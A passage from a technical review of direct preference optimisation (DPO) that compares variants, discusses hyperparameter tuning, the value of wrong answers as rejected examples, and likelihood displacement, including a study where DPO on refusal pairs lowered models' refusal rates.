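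The ranking also changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%, IPO at 81.4% and KTO at 80.2%. Much of the difference came from formatting, because SimPO's model was the most reliable at putting answers in the form the test required. Li estimates that the choice of loss changes the score by about one percentage point, but the highest and lowest of these four scores are 5.6 points apart. On a harder mathematics test, which Li gave only to the 1.5-billion-parameter models, five methods including SFT and online training scored within 0.54 points of one another.

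Other work has found variants that outperform DPO. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) tested SimPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO on emotional-support conversations and reported that some outperformed DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) tuned several algorithms, and only a length-normalised version of DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. In Sun's experiments, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 once the scores were adjusted for answer length. No variant is best throughout these studies, and the ranking depends on the task, the model size and the settings.

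### Widely used, well understood or best performing

Papers that call DPO "established" can mean three things, of which the easiest to defend is that it is widely used. DPO has been common since Zephyr and Tülu 2, and developers still included it in model pipelines in 2025 and 2026. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute the volume of research on DPO to its theoretical elegance and low compute requirements.

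Researchers also understand DPO well, including its faults. Hu and colleagues proved a limit on DPO, IPO and a broad family of similar losses. Suppose the reference model answers some prompts ideally and others badly. Under mild assumptions about the data, if training with one of these losses improves the bad answers, it also moves the ideal ones away from the ideal.

The multiplication prompt shows why. Suppose people prefer "102" to "one hundred and two" in 60% of comparisons, and the reference model already writes the two in a ratio of 60 to 40. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss is lowest at a log-ratio gap of 4.05, where the model writes "102" about 99% of the time. This is a fault if the developer wants the model to reflect the range of people's preferences, but not if the developer wants the most popular answer every time.

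The evidence does not support calling DPO the best-performing method. Lambert describes it as a path to a solid model but not to the best one. In Li's main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, an online method reached 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO reached 49.1%. SFT also beat DPO, at 54.4%, but the two used different data. SFT trained on the dataset's own solutions, while DPO trained on pairs built from the model's answers. A new method that beats DPO may therefore still be worse than SFT on the same problems.

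### What a fair DPO baseline requires

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning matters. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of β and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were 295 points apart on Elo, a rating system from chess, which means the better model wins 84.5% of direct comparisons. A researcher who compared a well-tuned new method with badly tuned DPO could therefore report that win rate even if the new method were identical to DPO. DPO's gain over the SFT model was smaller, at 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below the SFT model.

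Published DPO runs use very different settings. The table lists those from four papers, including *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which tuned both methods before comparing them. An epoch is one pass through the training file.

| Source | β | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
| Li | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 |
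| Jin and colleagues | 1.0 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 |

Both β and the learning rate vary by a factor of 100. Part of the difference in learning rate comes from Jin and colleagues' use of LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and usually needs larger updates. Tunstall and colleagues report a β of 0.1 for Zephyr, but *Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives their value as 0.01.

Researchers need to tune β and the learning rate together because β affects both the optimum and the speed of training. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that β multiplies the whole gradient. In the earlier softmax example, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the first step from 0.05η to 0.005η. At the same learning rate, a model trained with the smaller β may therefore hardly move from the reference model, even though its optimum is further away. Optimisers that rescale each update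 often offset part of this effect.

The new method and DPO should also get a similar amount of tuning. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) warns that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. *Pre-DPO* used a two-stage search that others could copy. It tried seven values of β for DPO at one learning rate, then tested the best two at four other learning rates, for a total of 15 runs. The same procedure gave SimPO 20 runs. Some tasks are less sensitive to tuning. In the paraphrase study, changing either β or the learning rate made only a modest difference.

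Validation loss, meaning the DPO loss on pairs kept out of training, is a poor way to choose DPO's settings. Mahadik and colleagues scored each choice of settings from 0 (the best available combination) to 1 (the worst). Choosing the lowest validation loss scored 0.62 on average on chat tests, and for the smallest model it led to the worst combination. Wang and colleagues used a better method, choosing DPO's settings and checkpoints by win rate against the SFT model on held-out prompts, without looking at the final test scores.

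Settings from another paper are only a starting point. When Mahadik and colleagues changed the preference dataset, the best combination of settings for the old data became the worst of the nine they compared, at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. Short trial runs were more useful, because after about 30% of training the ranking of combinations already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

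A fair report also gives the score of the SFT model from which DPO started. In Jin and colleagues' main experiment, DPO lowered the SFT model's score on a test of writing abstracts from 0.367 to 0.249. It also lowered the score on two of the other three tasks. They attribute the drops to the training pairs, in which the rejected answer was a random output of the base model. With the same loss but more carefully selected pairs, the abstract-writing score rose to 0.448. This supports their explanation, although they do not report whether other settings would have improved the results with random pairs.

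Answer length can determine which method wins. On AlpacaEval 2, Sun's Llama-3 model won 39.5% of comparisons after DPO and 37.7% after SimPO, but DPO's answers were about 8% longer. With length adjustment, SimPO led by 44.0% to 41.8%. The same reversal occurred with a Gemma model, so a baseline needs raw and length-adjusted win rates as well as the average answer length.

DPO's accuracy can also vary between runs. Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, changing only the random seed, and it scored 16.5% on GSM8K in one run and 12.4% in the other. That 4.1-point gap is as large as ORPO's lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters.

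## How much do the erroneous answers teach?

Even when a well-tuned DPO run beats SFT, the comparison does not show how much the rejected answers contributed, because the two methods also differ in their loss and often in their data. Several groups have therefore varied the wrong answers separately. They found that plausible wrong answers usually help more than obviously wrong ones, but that for open-ended writing the quality of the chosen answers matters more than that of the rejected ones.

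### A separate model for wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned two copies of the same language model with SFT, one on correct answers and the other on wrong ones. Their method, Likra (short for likelihood ratio), answers a multiple-choice question by computing a score for each option and picking the highest:

score = log π₊(y | x) − log π₋(y | x)

Here π₊ is the copy trained on correct answers and π₋ is the copy trained on wrong ones. Suppose the question is "Which substance is a compound?" and π₊ gives "salt water" a probability of 0.35 and "table salt" 0.30. On its own, π₊ would choose the wrong option. If π₋ gives them 0.50 and 0.10, the ratios π₊/π₋ are 0.7 for salt water and 3 for table salt, so Likra correctly chooses table salt. Using two copies also let the researchers vary the number of wrong examples while keeping the number of correct ones fixed, which DPO's pairs do not allow.

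The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a short text.

| Model and test | Before training | SFT on correct answers | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

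Most of the improvement on ARC came between 64 and 256 wrong examples. Going from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates, added nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of correct examples added less than one point on average. Likra did almost as well when the untrained base model replaced π₊, so it hardly needed correct examples. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already had the knowledge to answer the questions, since a few hundred wrong answers contain little science. After training, π₋ also gave lower probabilities to the correct answers of test questions, although it had never seen a correct answer.

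The most useful wrong answers were near-misses, taken from the question's own options. Wrong answers from other ARC questions helped less, and HellaSwag endings with no connection to science helped least, though they still brought accuracy to 70%, above SFT. Part of the gain may come from learning how exam writers phrase wrong options. But wrong answers from other ARC questions have the same style, so style cannot explain why near-misses worked better than those did.

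All of these results concern choosing between given options. Likra cannot easily generate text because it has two models and no single distribution to sample from. The 15-point lead over SFT therefore shows that wrong examples help a model recognise errors, but it does not show whether they help the model write better answers.

### Better chosen answers or worse rejected ones?

For written answers, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the chosen answers matter most. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already undergone SFT. Each prompt came with five answers, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. In some runs they always used the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In others they always used the worst as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval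 2 scores, averaged over three runs, for prompts from two collections.

| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, lowering the quality of the chosen answers reduced performance by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answers reduced it by at most 2.9. Pan and colleagues then widened the quality gap by using worse rejected answers with the same chosen answers, and performance rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

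They also derived a formula for the model that DPO aims at. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen answers to a prompt and π_l the distribution of rejected ones. If the file pairs them independently, DPO's loss is lowest when

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

Among all pairs of two particular answers, a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are π_w(a)π_l(b) to π_w(b)π_l(a). DPO's loss is lowest when the margin equals the logarithm of these odds, which happens when β times each answer's log-ratio equals log(π_w / π_l) plus a constant. This holds even if the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

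Pan and colleagues read the formula as evidence that chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve and that rejected answers often matter less. The results for the multiplication prompt are more mixed. The table uses β = 1 and the earlier reference probabilities of 0.40 for 102, 0.40 for 112, 0.15 for 92 and 0.05 for off-topic answers. Each cell lists the answers in that order.

| Chosen answers in the file | Rejected answers in the file | Model after DPO |
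|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 8%, 2% | 10%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 96.1%, 2.4%, 1.2%, 0.3% |
| 80%, 10%, 8%, 2% | 10%, 10%, 10%, 70% | 86.0%, 10.7%, 3.2%, 0.04% |
| 40%, 40%, 15%, 5% | 10%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 79.2%, 15.8%, 3.7%, 1.2% |

The worse chosen answers in the bottom row harm the trained model most. But in the middle row, where most rejected answers are off-topic, the near-miss 112 remains more than four times as likely as in the top row. The trained model can also be correct more often than the chosen answers. In the top row, it is correct 96% of the time, although only 80% of the chosen answers are, because the rejected answers also carry information about which answer is right.

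### When rejected answers add almost nothing

Pan and colleagues also proved that when the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model keeps generating new rejected ones, DPO with a small β does nearly the same as SFT on the chosen answers, with a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. Because probabilities must sum to one, the gradients of the log-probabilities of answers sampled from the model average to zero. Lowering those log-probabilities therefore doesn't move the model in any particular direction on average.

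Their experimental results were consistent with this. On AlpacaEval 2, this form of DPO scored 19.0 with Open Assistant prompts and 37.6 with UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 18.7 and 35.8 for SFT. But the proof assumes that nobody checks the rejected answers, so some of them may be good. If a verifier keeps only wrong answers as the rejected ones, the pushes no longer cancel, and the update lowers the total probability of wrong answers.

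The same SFT runs give a rough measure of what rejected answers add to ordinary offline DPO. On UltraFeedback, SFT on the best answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8, and DPO with the best and worst answers raised it to 36.5, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without rejected answers. The gap was wider on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (57.1 for SFT and 62.2 for DPO), and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects (61.6 and 64.8). Rejected answers may therefore improve factual accuracy more than chat quality, although a difference in training settings could also explain part of these gaps.

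### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies are compatible, because wrong answers can be valuable even if making them worse adds little. Likra's score, log(π₊ / π₋), is the same kind of ratio as the log(π_w / π_l) in Pan and colleagues' formula, but the experiments tested different things. Hamdan and Yuret compared results with and without π₋, while Pan and colleagues kept rejected answers in every DPO pair and varied how bad they were.

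The tasks also differ. A multiple-choice test includes the correct answer, so the model only has to rank it above the others. To write a good essay or explanation, the model needs examples of good writing, which wrong answers do not provide. Rejected answers in UltraFeedback are also often acceptable but weaker than the chosen ones, whereas wrong options in ARC are false.

Rejected answers mattered a good deal in one of Pan and colleagues' experiments. When they made 10% of the training data on-policy, using rejected answers the model had generated itself, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger gain than from any change in the quality of the rejected answers. With low-quality chosen answers, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. A model's own mistakes therefore seem especially useful if the chosen answers are good.

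### What each half of the DPO update does

Wang and colleagues measured how the chosen and rejected terms of DPO's gradient each contribute over a whole training run, using a method they call endpoint probing:

1. They train a model with DPO and save checkpoints along the way.
2. The finished model answers a set of prompts that were not in the training data. These answers are the endpoints.
3. At each checkpoint, they compute the gradient of the endpoint loss, −log π(endpoint | prompt). They also compute the gradients of the chosen and rejected terms separately.
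4. They take the dot product of the endpoint gradient with each of the other two. A positive result means that a small update on that term alone would make the finished model's answers more likely, and a negative result means that it would make them less likely.

The researchers checked the method by taking real training steps and measuring how much the endpoint loss changed. These changes matched the dot products almost perfectly.

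For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, the chosen term moved it towards its final answers on new UltraFeedback prompts, while the rejected term showed no clear sign of doing so. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, which covers similar requests but was not used in training, the chosen term at first moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected term moved it away, but later in training these effects reversed. In Qwen3-1.7B, too, the rejected term had a sustained pull towards the final answers only late in training.

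A term that moves the model away from its final answers is not necessarily harmful, because those answers may not be the best ones available. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the rejected term early in training or the chosen term late in training, when each had a negative score. The win rate fell in both cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that each term keeps the other from pushing the model too far. Removing a term also changes the size of the updates, which may explain some of the drop.

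This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that, on familiar kinds of prompts, performance depends mostly on the chosen answers. It also suggests how rejected answers could help DPO generalise to new prompts, but the evidence for that comes from two small models and one alternative set of prompts.

### Plausible errors against obvious ones

One reason to prefer near-misses is that they focus DPO's update on the mistake. The correct answer 102 and the wrong answer 112 begin with the same digit, so DPO's two terms cancel on that digit and the update concentrates on what follows. An off-topic answer differs from 102 throughout, so rejecting it mostly teaches the model to stay on topic, which it already does 95% of the time. However, training on nearly identical pairs can make the correct answer less likely as well as the wrong one.

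*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of error while keeping the correct answers fixed. Its method, CBPO, differs from DPO but starts from the same exact solution to the RLHF objective. For every answer, CBPO computes the optimal model's log-ratio, r/β − log Z, and penalises the squared difference between that and the current model's log-ratio. Each wrong answer therefore has a finite target log-ratio.

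They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,254 mathematics problems, each with two correct solutions written by a larger model. They then added one wrong solution from the same larger model to each problem. The table shows the share of sampled answers that were correct, averaged over four mathematics tests.

| Wrong solution added | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16% | – |
| Clearly invalid reasoning | 42.64% | −0.52 |
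| No final answer that the verifier can read | 43.19% | +0.03 |
| Readable but wrong final answer | 44.80% | +1.64 |
| Mostly valid reasoning with one local error | 45.18% | +2.02 |

The number of errors also mattered. Adding the first available wrong solution, of whatever kind, raised accuracy to 44.56%, but adding a second lowered it to 44.11%. In another test, each problem had three solutions from the larger model. Accuracy was 43.46% when all three were correct, 44.56% when one was wrong and 42.50% when all three were wrong.

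These comparisons used one random seed, although accuracy in the main experiments varied by only about 0.02 points across five seeds. A more important limitation is that every run also trained on 40 of the model's own answers per problem, many of them wrong. For 37% of the problems, at most one of the first 24 answers was correct. Even the "none" condition therefore included many errors, so the experiment measures the value of adding one more from a stronger model.

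DPO gained much less from the larger model's wrong solutions. Cheng and colleagues ran it on pairs built from the same file and compared it with SFT on the correct solutions. DPO scored 37.03% against SFT's 36.82% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 61.87% against 61.53% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested plausible errors with DPO itself. They first used reinforcement learning to train a model to write convincing wrong solutions. Its reward was highest when the final answer was wrong but a reward model and a second language model rated the reasoning highly, and it was penalised for bad formatting. They then used DPO to train three other models that had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics, with these wrong solutions as the rejected answers and each model's own correct solutions as the chosen ones.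 For comparison, they also ran DPO with ordinary wrong answers obtained by sampling.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO with ordinary errors | DPO with plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

The table gives the mean of the seven benchmark scores. The paper prints lower averages because it divides the sum of the seven scores by eight. Ordinary errors made all three models worse, and plausible errors improved them by 0.3 to 0.6 points, well short of the 2.03% in the abstract. A specially trained model wrote the plausible errors, so the two kinds of rejected answer may differ in more than plausibility.

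In the same study, Di and colleagues removed the requirement that the final answer be incorrect, so the generator could produce correct solutions that were still treated as rejected. When they trained the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this output, its average on five mathematics tests fell from 33.3 to 27.0. With the requirement in place, the average rose to 34.5, a gain smaller than the loss caused by mislabelled answers.

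### A case where wrong options gave mixed results

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, ran DPO on questions from medical exams. The chosen answer was the correct option, and the rejected answer was one of the three wrong options, picked at random. The models then had to write the answer without seeing the options. The table gives the share of 500 test questions that they answered correctly.

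| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |

Tanna and Jindal blame the two stronger models' poor results on the rejected answers, which they describe as arbitrary errors rather than near-misses. But Hamdan and Yuret selected what they call near-misses in the same way, at random from the question's own wrong options, so the plausibility of the wrong answers alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results. Writing an answer is also harder than picking one, and Tanna and Jindal ran DPO only once per model, with a single β and learning rate. The loss for the two stronger models fell almost to zero around step 400 and then rose again, which points to unstable training.

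A fair test of near-misses would hold the model, the chosen answers and the source of the errors constant, and would measure directly how plausible the errors are. Cheng and colleagues come closest, but they use a different loss.

### Wrong solutions as text to imitate

Wrong solutions can also be useful without DPO. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) used them as ordinary SFT data, which makes a model more likely to produce them, whereas DPO makes it less likely. They had Qwen3-8B write step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and MMLU questions. They then trained five other models, some smaller and some larger, on either the solutions with correct final answers or those with wrong ones. The table gives average scores on subjects outside the training data, which are general reasoning for models trained on mathematics and mathematics for models trained on MMLU.

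| Model | Mathematics, correct | Mathematics, wrong | MMLU, correct | MMLU, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.5 | 52.4 | 35.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 | 66.2 | 50.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.9 | 75.8 | 61.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.3 | 81.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 51.1 | 9.7 | 14.0 |

After training on mathematics, the models that had learned from wrong solutions led by 10 to 15 points. They did not always score lower in mathematics itself. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 with either kind of solution, while the 14-billion-parameter one scored 68.2 with correct solutions and 63.8 with wrong ones. Tian and colleagues argue that wrong solutions contain many valid steps and vary more than correct ones, which keeps the model from memorising a few solution patterns. Models trained on wrong solutions also spread their probability over more possible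 next words, and wrote "maybe" and "wait" more often.

But many of the "wrong" mathematics solutions may have been right. When Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, it put 2,599 of 3,660 (71%) in a category called "evaluation system". Di and colleagues, who adopted the same categories, define it as an incorrect reference answer or a failure to read the model's answer. Because these are grading faults, the large gains in general reasoning are weak evidence that models learn anything from errors. On MMLU, only 23% of the wrong solutions fell into this category, and the advantage was smaller and appeared in three of the five models.

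Di and colleagues also applied SFT on wrong solutions to their three models after reinforcement learning. Each model's average score fell, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The method may work better on a base model, which still has basic reasoning habits to learn, than on one that already solves problems well.

### Earlier evidence on where the error is

Two years earlier, work on DPO had already drawn on the idea that a wrong solution contains useful steps. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they used standard DPO with the trained model's own wrong solutions as the rejected answers, performance largely stopped improving as they added problems.

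They attributed this to DPO treating a solution as a single unit. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 6 + 5 by writing "17 × 6 = 112" and then "112 + 5 = 117". The addition is correct, but standard DPO lowers the probability of both steps. Setlur and colleagues instead had the model continue from each step to estimate where it could first no longer be expected to reach the right answer. They ended the rejected answer at that step, so here it would contain only "17 × 6 = 112".

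With this change, training on wrong solutions improved the results as much as using eight times the correct data would have. Training on the model's own correct solutions improved them only as much as doubling the correct data would have. Adding many more of these solutions could make the results worse, because some reached the right answer through a faulty or irrelevant step. Contrasting correct solutions with wrong ones helped the model unlearn such steps.

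The eightfold figure is for the amount of data, and the effect on accuracy was smaller. In the experiments with correct solutions, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on the harder MATH test, where D is the number of training examples. At those rates, eight times as much data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

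## Why can DPO make correct answers less likely?

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as the earlier example of poor coverage showed. In a milder case, again with β = 0.1, training brings the log-ratios to −1 for 102 and −4 for 112. The margin rises to 0.3 and the loss falls, but the model now gives the correct answer 15% of the time instead of 40%.

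| | 102 | 112 | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.693 |
| Log-ratios of −1 and −4 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.846 | 0.554 |
| Log-ratios of +0.4 and −2.6 | 0.597 | 0.030 | 0.374 | 0.554 |

The last two models have the same loss because adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the margin unchanged. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the result likelihood displacement: the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls while the loss improves. This is common in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell across its test set.

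Like the earlier contrast without a reference model, DPO's loss leaves far more room to lower the probability of the rejected answer than to raise that of the chosen one, as *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out. Raising the probability of the chosen answer, 102, from 0.40 to 1 would add only 0.09 to the margin, but making the rejected answer, 112, a thousand times less likely would add 0.69.

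This shows that displacement is possible, but it doesn't explain why training would cause it. In the earlier softmax model, where every answer has its own score, a DPO step on one pair always makes 102 more likely, but in a real network the answers share parameters.

### Similar answers pull each other down

A language model summarises the prompt and the tokens so far in a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a list of numbers. The token's score is the inner product of its list and the hidden embedding, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For a pair of one-token answers, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, which may include the meaning the developer wanted to reinforce.

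Suppose the lists have two entries each: (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". Training raises the probability of "No" relative to "Never", so it moves the hidden embedding in the direction (−1, 1). A small step of size η changes the score of "No" by −η, of "Never" by −3η and of "Yes" by +3η. If their probabilities start at 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the log-probabilities change by the same amounts. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but its own probability falls and that of "Yes" rises.

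Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, ran SFT on the chosen words, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
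|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

"Unintentional Unalignment" derives a similarity measure for longer answers, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let s₊ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and s₋ the sum along the rejected one. The score is the inner product of s₊ and s₋ minus the inner product of s₊ with itself. In the paper's experiments, UltraFeedback pairs were sorted by this score and DPO was run on groups of 512. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the groups with low scores it rose.

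The most serious consequence appeared when DPO was used to train models to refuse unsafe requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two answers to every unsafe request in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. Because both models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on new prompts. The training data included no examples meant to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drops.

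Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusal rates by filtering the data. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates fell again when they kept more, so this fix requires discarding most of the data.

### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

Developers often produce wrong answers by editing correct ones, which makes the two nearly identical. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) had a model insert a specified error, such as a missing required parameter, into each correct tool call (also known as a function call). When they ran DPO on these pairs, the gradient shrank almost to zero, and the log-probabilities of the correct calls fell along with those of the wrong ones.

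The gradient shrinks because DPO's two terms cancel on the tokens before the error and nearly cancel on those after it. Pal and colleagues, whose analysis Cui and colleagues build on, explain why the correct answer can become less likely. Suppose the chosen answer is "102 apples" and the rejected answer is "112 apples", and the model gives "apples" a probability of 0.98 after 102 but only 0.90 after 112. The chosen term raises the score of "apples" in proportion to 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, while the rejected term lowers it in proportion to 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. If the two contexts are so alike that the model hardly distinguishes them, the net effect is to lower the probability of "apples" in the correct answer, even though the word was right in both.

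*TD-DPO* (2026) found a related pattern in models trained for autism-intervention dialogues. DPO changed the tokens that differed between answers about as much as a variant designed to concentrate on those differences did, but it disturbed the shared tokens more. It also lowered the probability of the token that ends an answer, and its models were more prone to repetitive loops.

Cui and colleagues switched from DPO to KTO, which gives the good and bad answers separate weights. Llama-3.1-8B's average score for choosing the right tool and parameters rose from 64.7 before training to 73.4 after. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from replacing DPO.

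A small number of differing tokens does not reliably predict displacement in every dataset. Razin and colleagues also grouped UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other. Edit distance did not predict displacement, and the chosen answers became more likely in almost every group. The results may differ because UltraFeedback's answers were written separately, while the tool calls are edited copies.

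### Probability moves to answers the model already favours

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) identifies another mechanism, the squeezing effect, to explain why running DPO for too long on off-policy data makes even the desired answers less likely. Making an unlikely answer even less likely frees almost no probability, but it raises the score of the model's most likely answer more than any other.

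In the softmax model, rejecting a likely answer has a different effect from rejecting an unlikely one. Suppose a model favours the wrong answer, 112. The table gives the change in each log-probability, in multiples of a small step size η, when training applies only the rejected half of a DPO update.

| | 112 | 102 | 92 | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
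| Change when 112 is the rejected answer | −0.24 | +0.42 | +0.27 | +0.22 |
| Change when the off-topic reply is the rejected answer | +0.22 | −0.14 | −0.29 | −1.34 |

Rejecting 112 makes every other answer more likely, whereas rejecting the off-topic reply makes only 112 more likely and the correct answer less likely. In a full DPO update on one-token answers, the chosen half would offset this drop in the correct answer's probability. In long answers, the rejected half also changes the model's predictions after tokens that never occur in the chosen answer, where nothing directly offsets the change.

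This is a reason to prefer on-policy errors, since a model is more likely to produce its own mistakes than another model's. For off-policy answers, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes extending the training data before DPO so that the rejected answers are no longer so unlikely. The probabilities of other answers then fell more slowly during DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes the optimiser to avoid directions in which the effect of a rejected answer grows fastest.

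Because of these two mechanisms, a good rejected answer should be something the model might really write, but its substance should differ clearly from that of the chosen answer. An off-topic reply is unsuitable because the model is unlikely to write it, as is a polite refusal paired with another polite refusal, because the two differ too little in substance.

### When the fall is harmless

A fall in the chosen answer's probability does no harm if equally good answers replace it. Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". Replacing "102" with "The answer is 102" is equally harmless. This matters most for long answers, because the exact wording of a 300-word reply always has a tiny probability, and a user would not mind a good paraphrase. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general chat, since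 DPO has often improved general chat models.

Some fall in the probability of correct answers is also to be expected. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument for this based on the KL divergence. If the chosen answers resemble samples from the reference model, as they may after SFT on them, their average log-ratio is about −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero if the model has not changed and negative if it has. In the earlier table of optimal models, the optimum at β = 1 raised the probability of 102 from 0.40 to 0.644, yet the average log-ratio over the reference model's own answers was −0.12. The argument concerns an average, so not every correct answer has to become less likely.

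A developer therefore cannot tell from the log-probabilities recorded during training whether displacement is harmful. The developer has to sample new answers from the trained model and grade them, which takes one line of code for 17 × 6.

### Adding a likelihood term, and DPO-Positive

The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer to DPO's loss:

loss = −log σ(margin) − α · log π(chosen | x)

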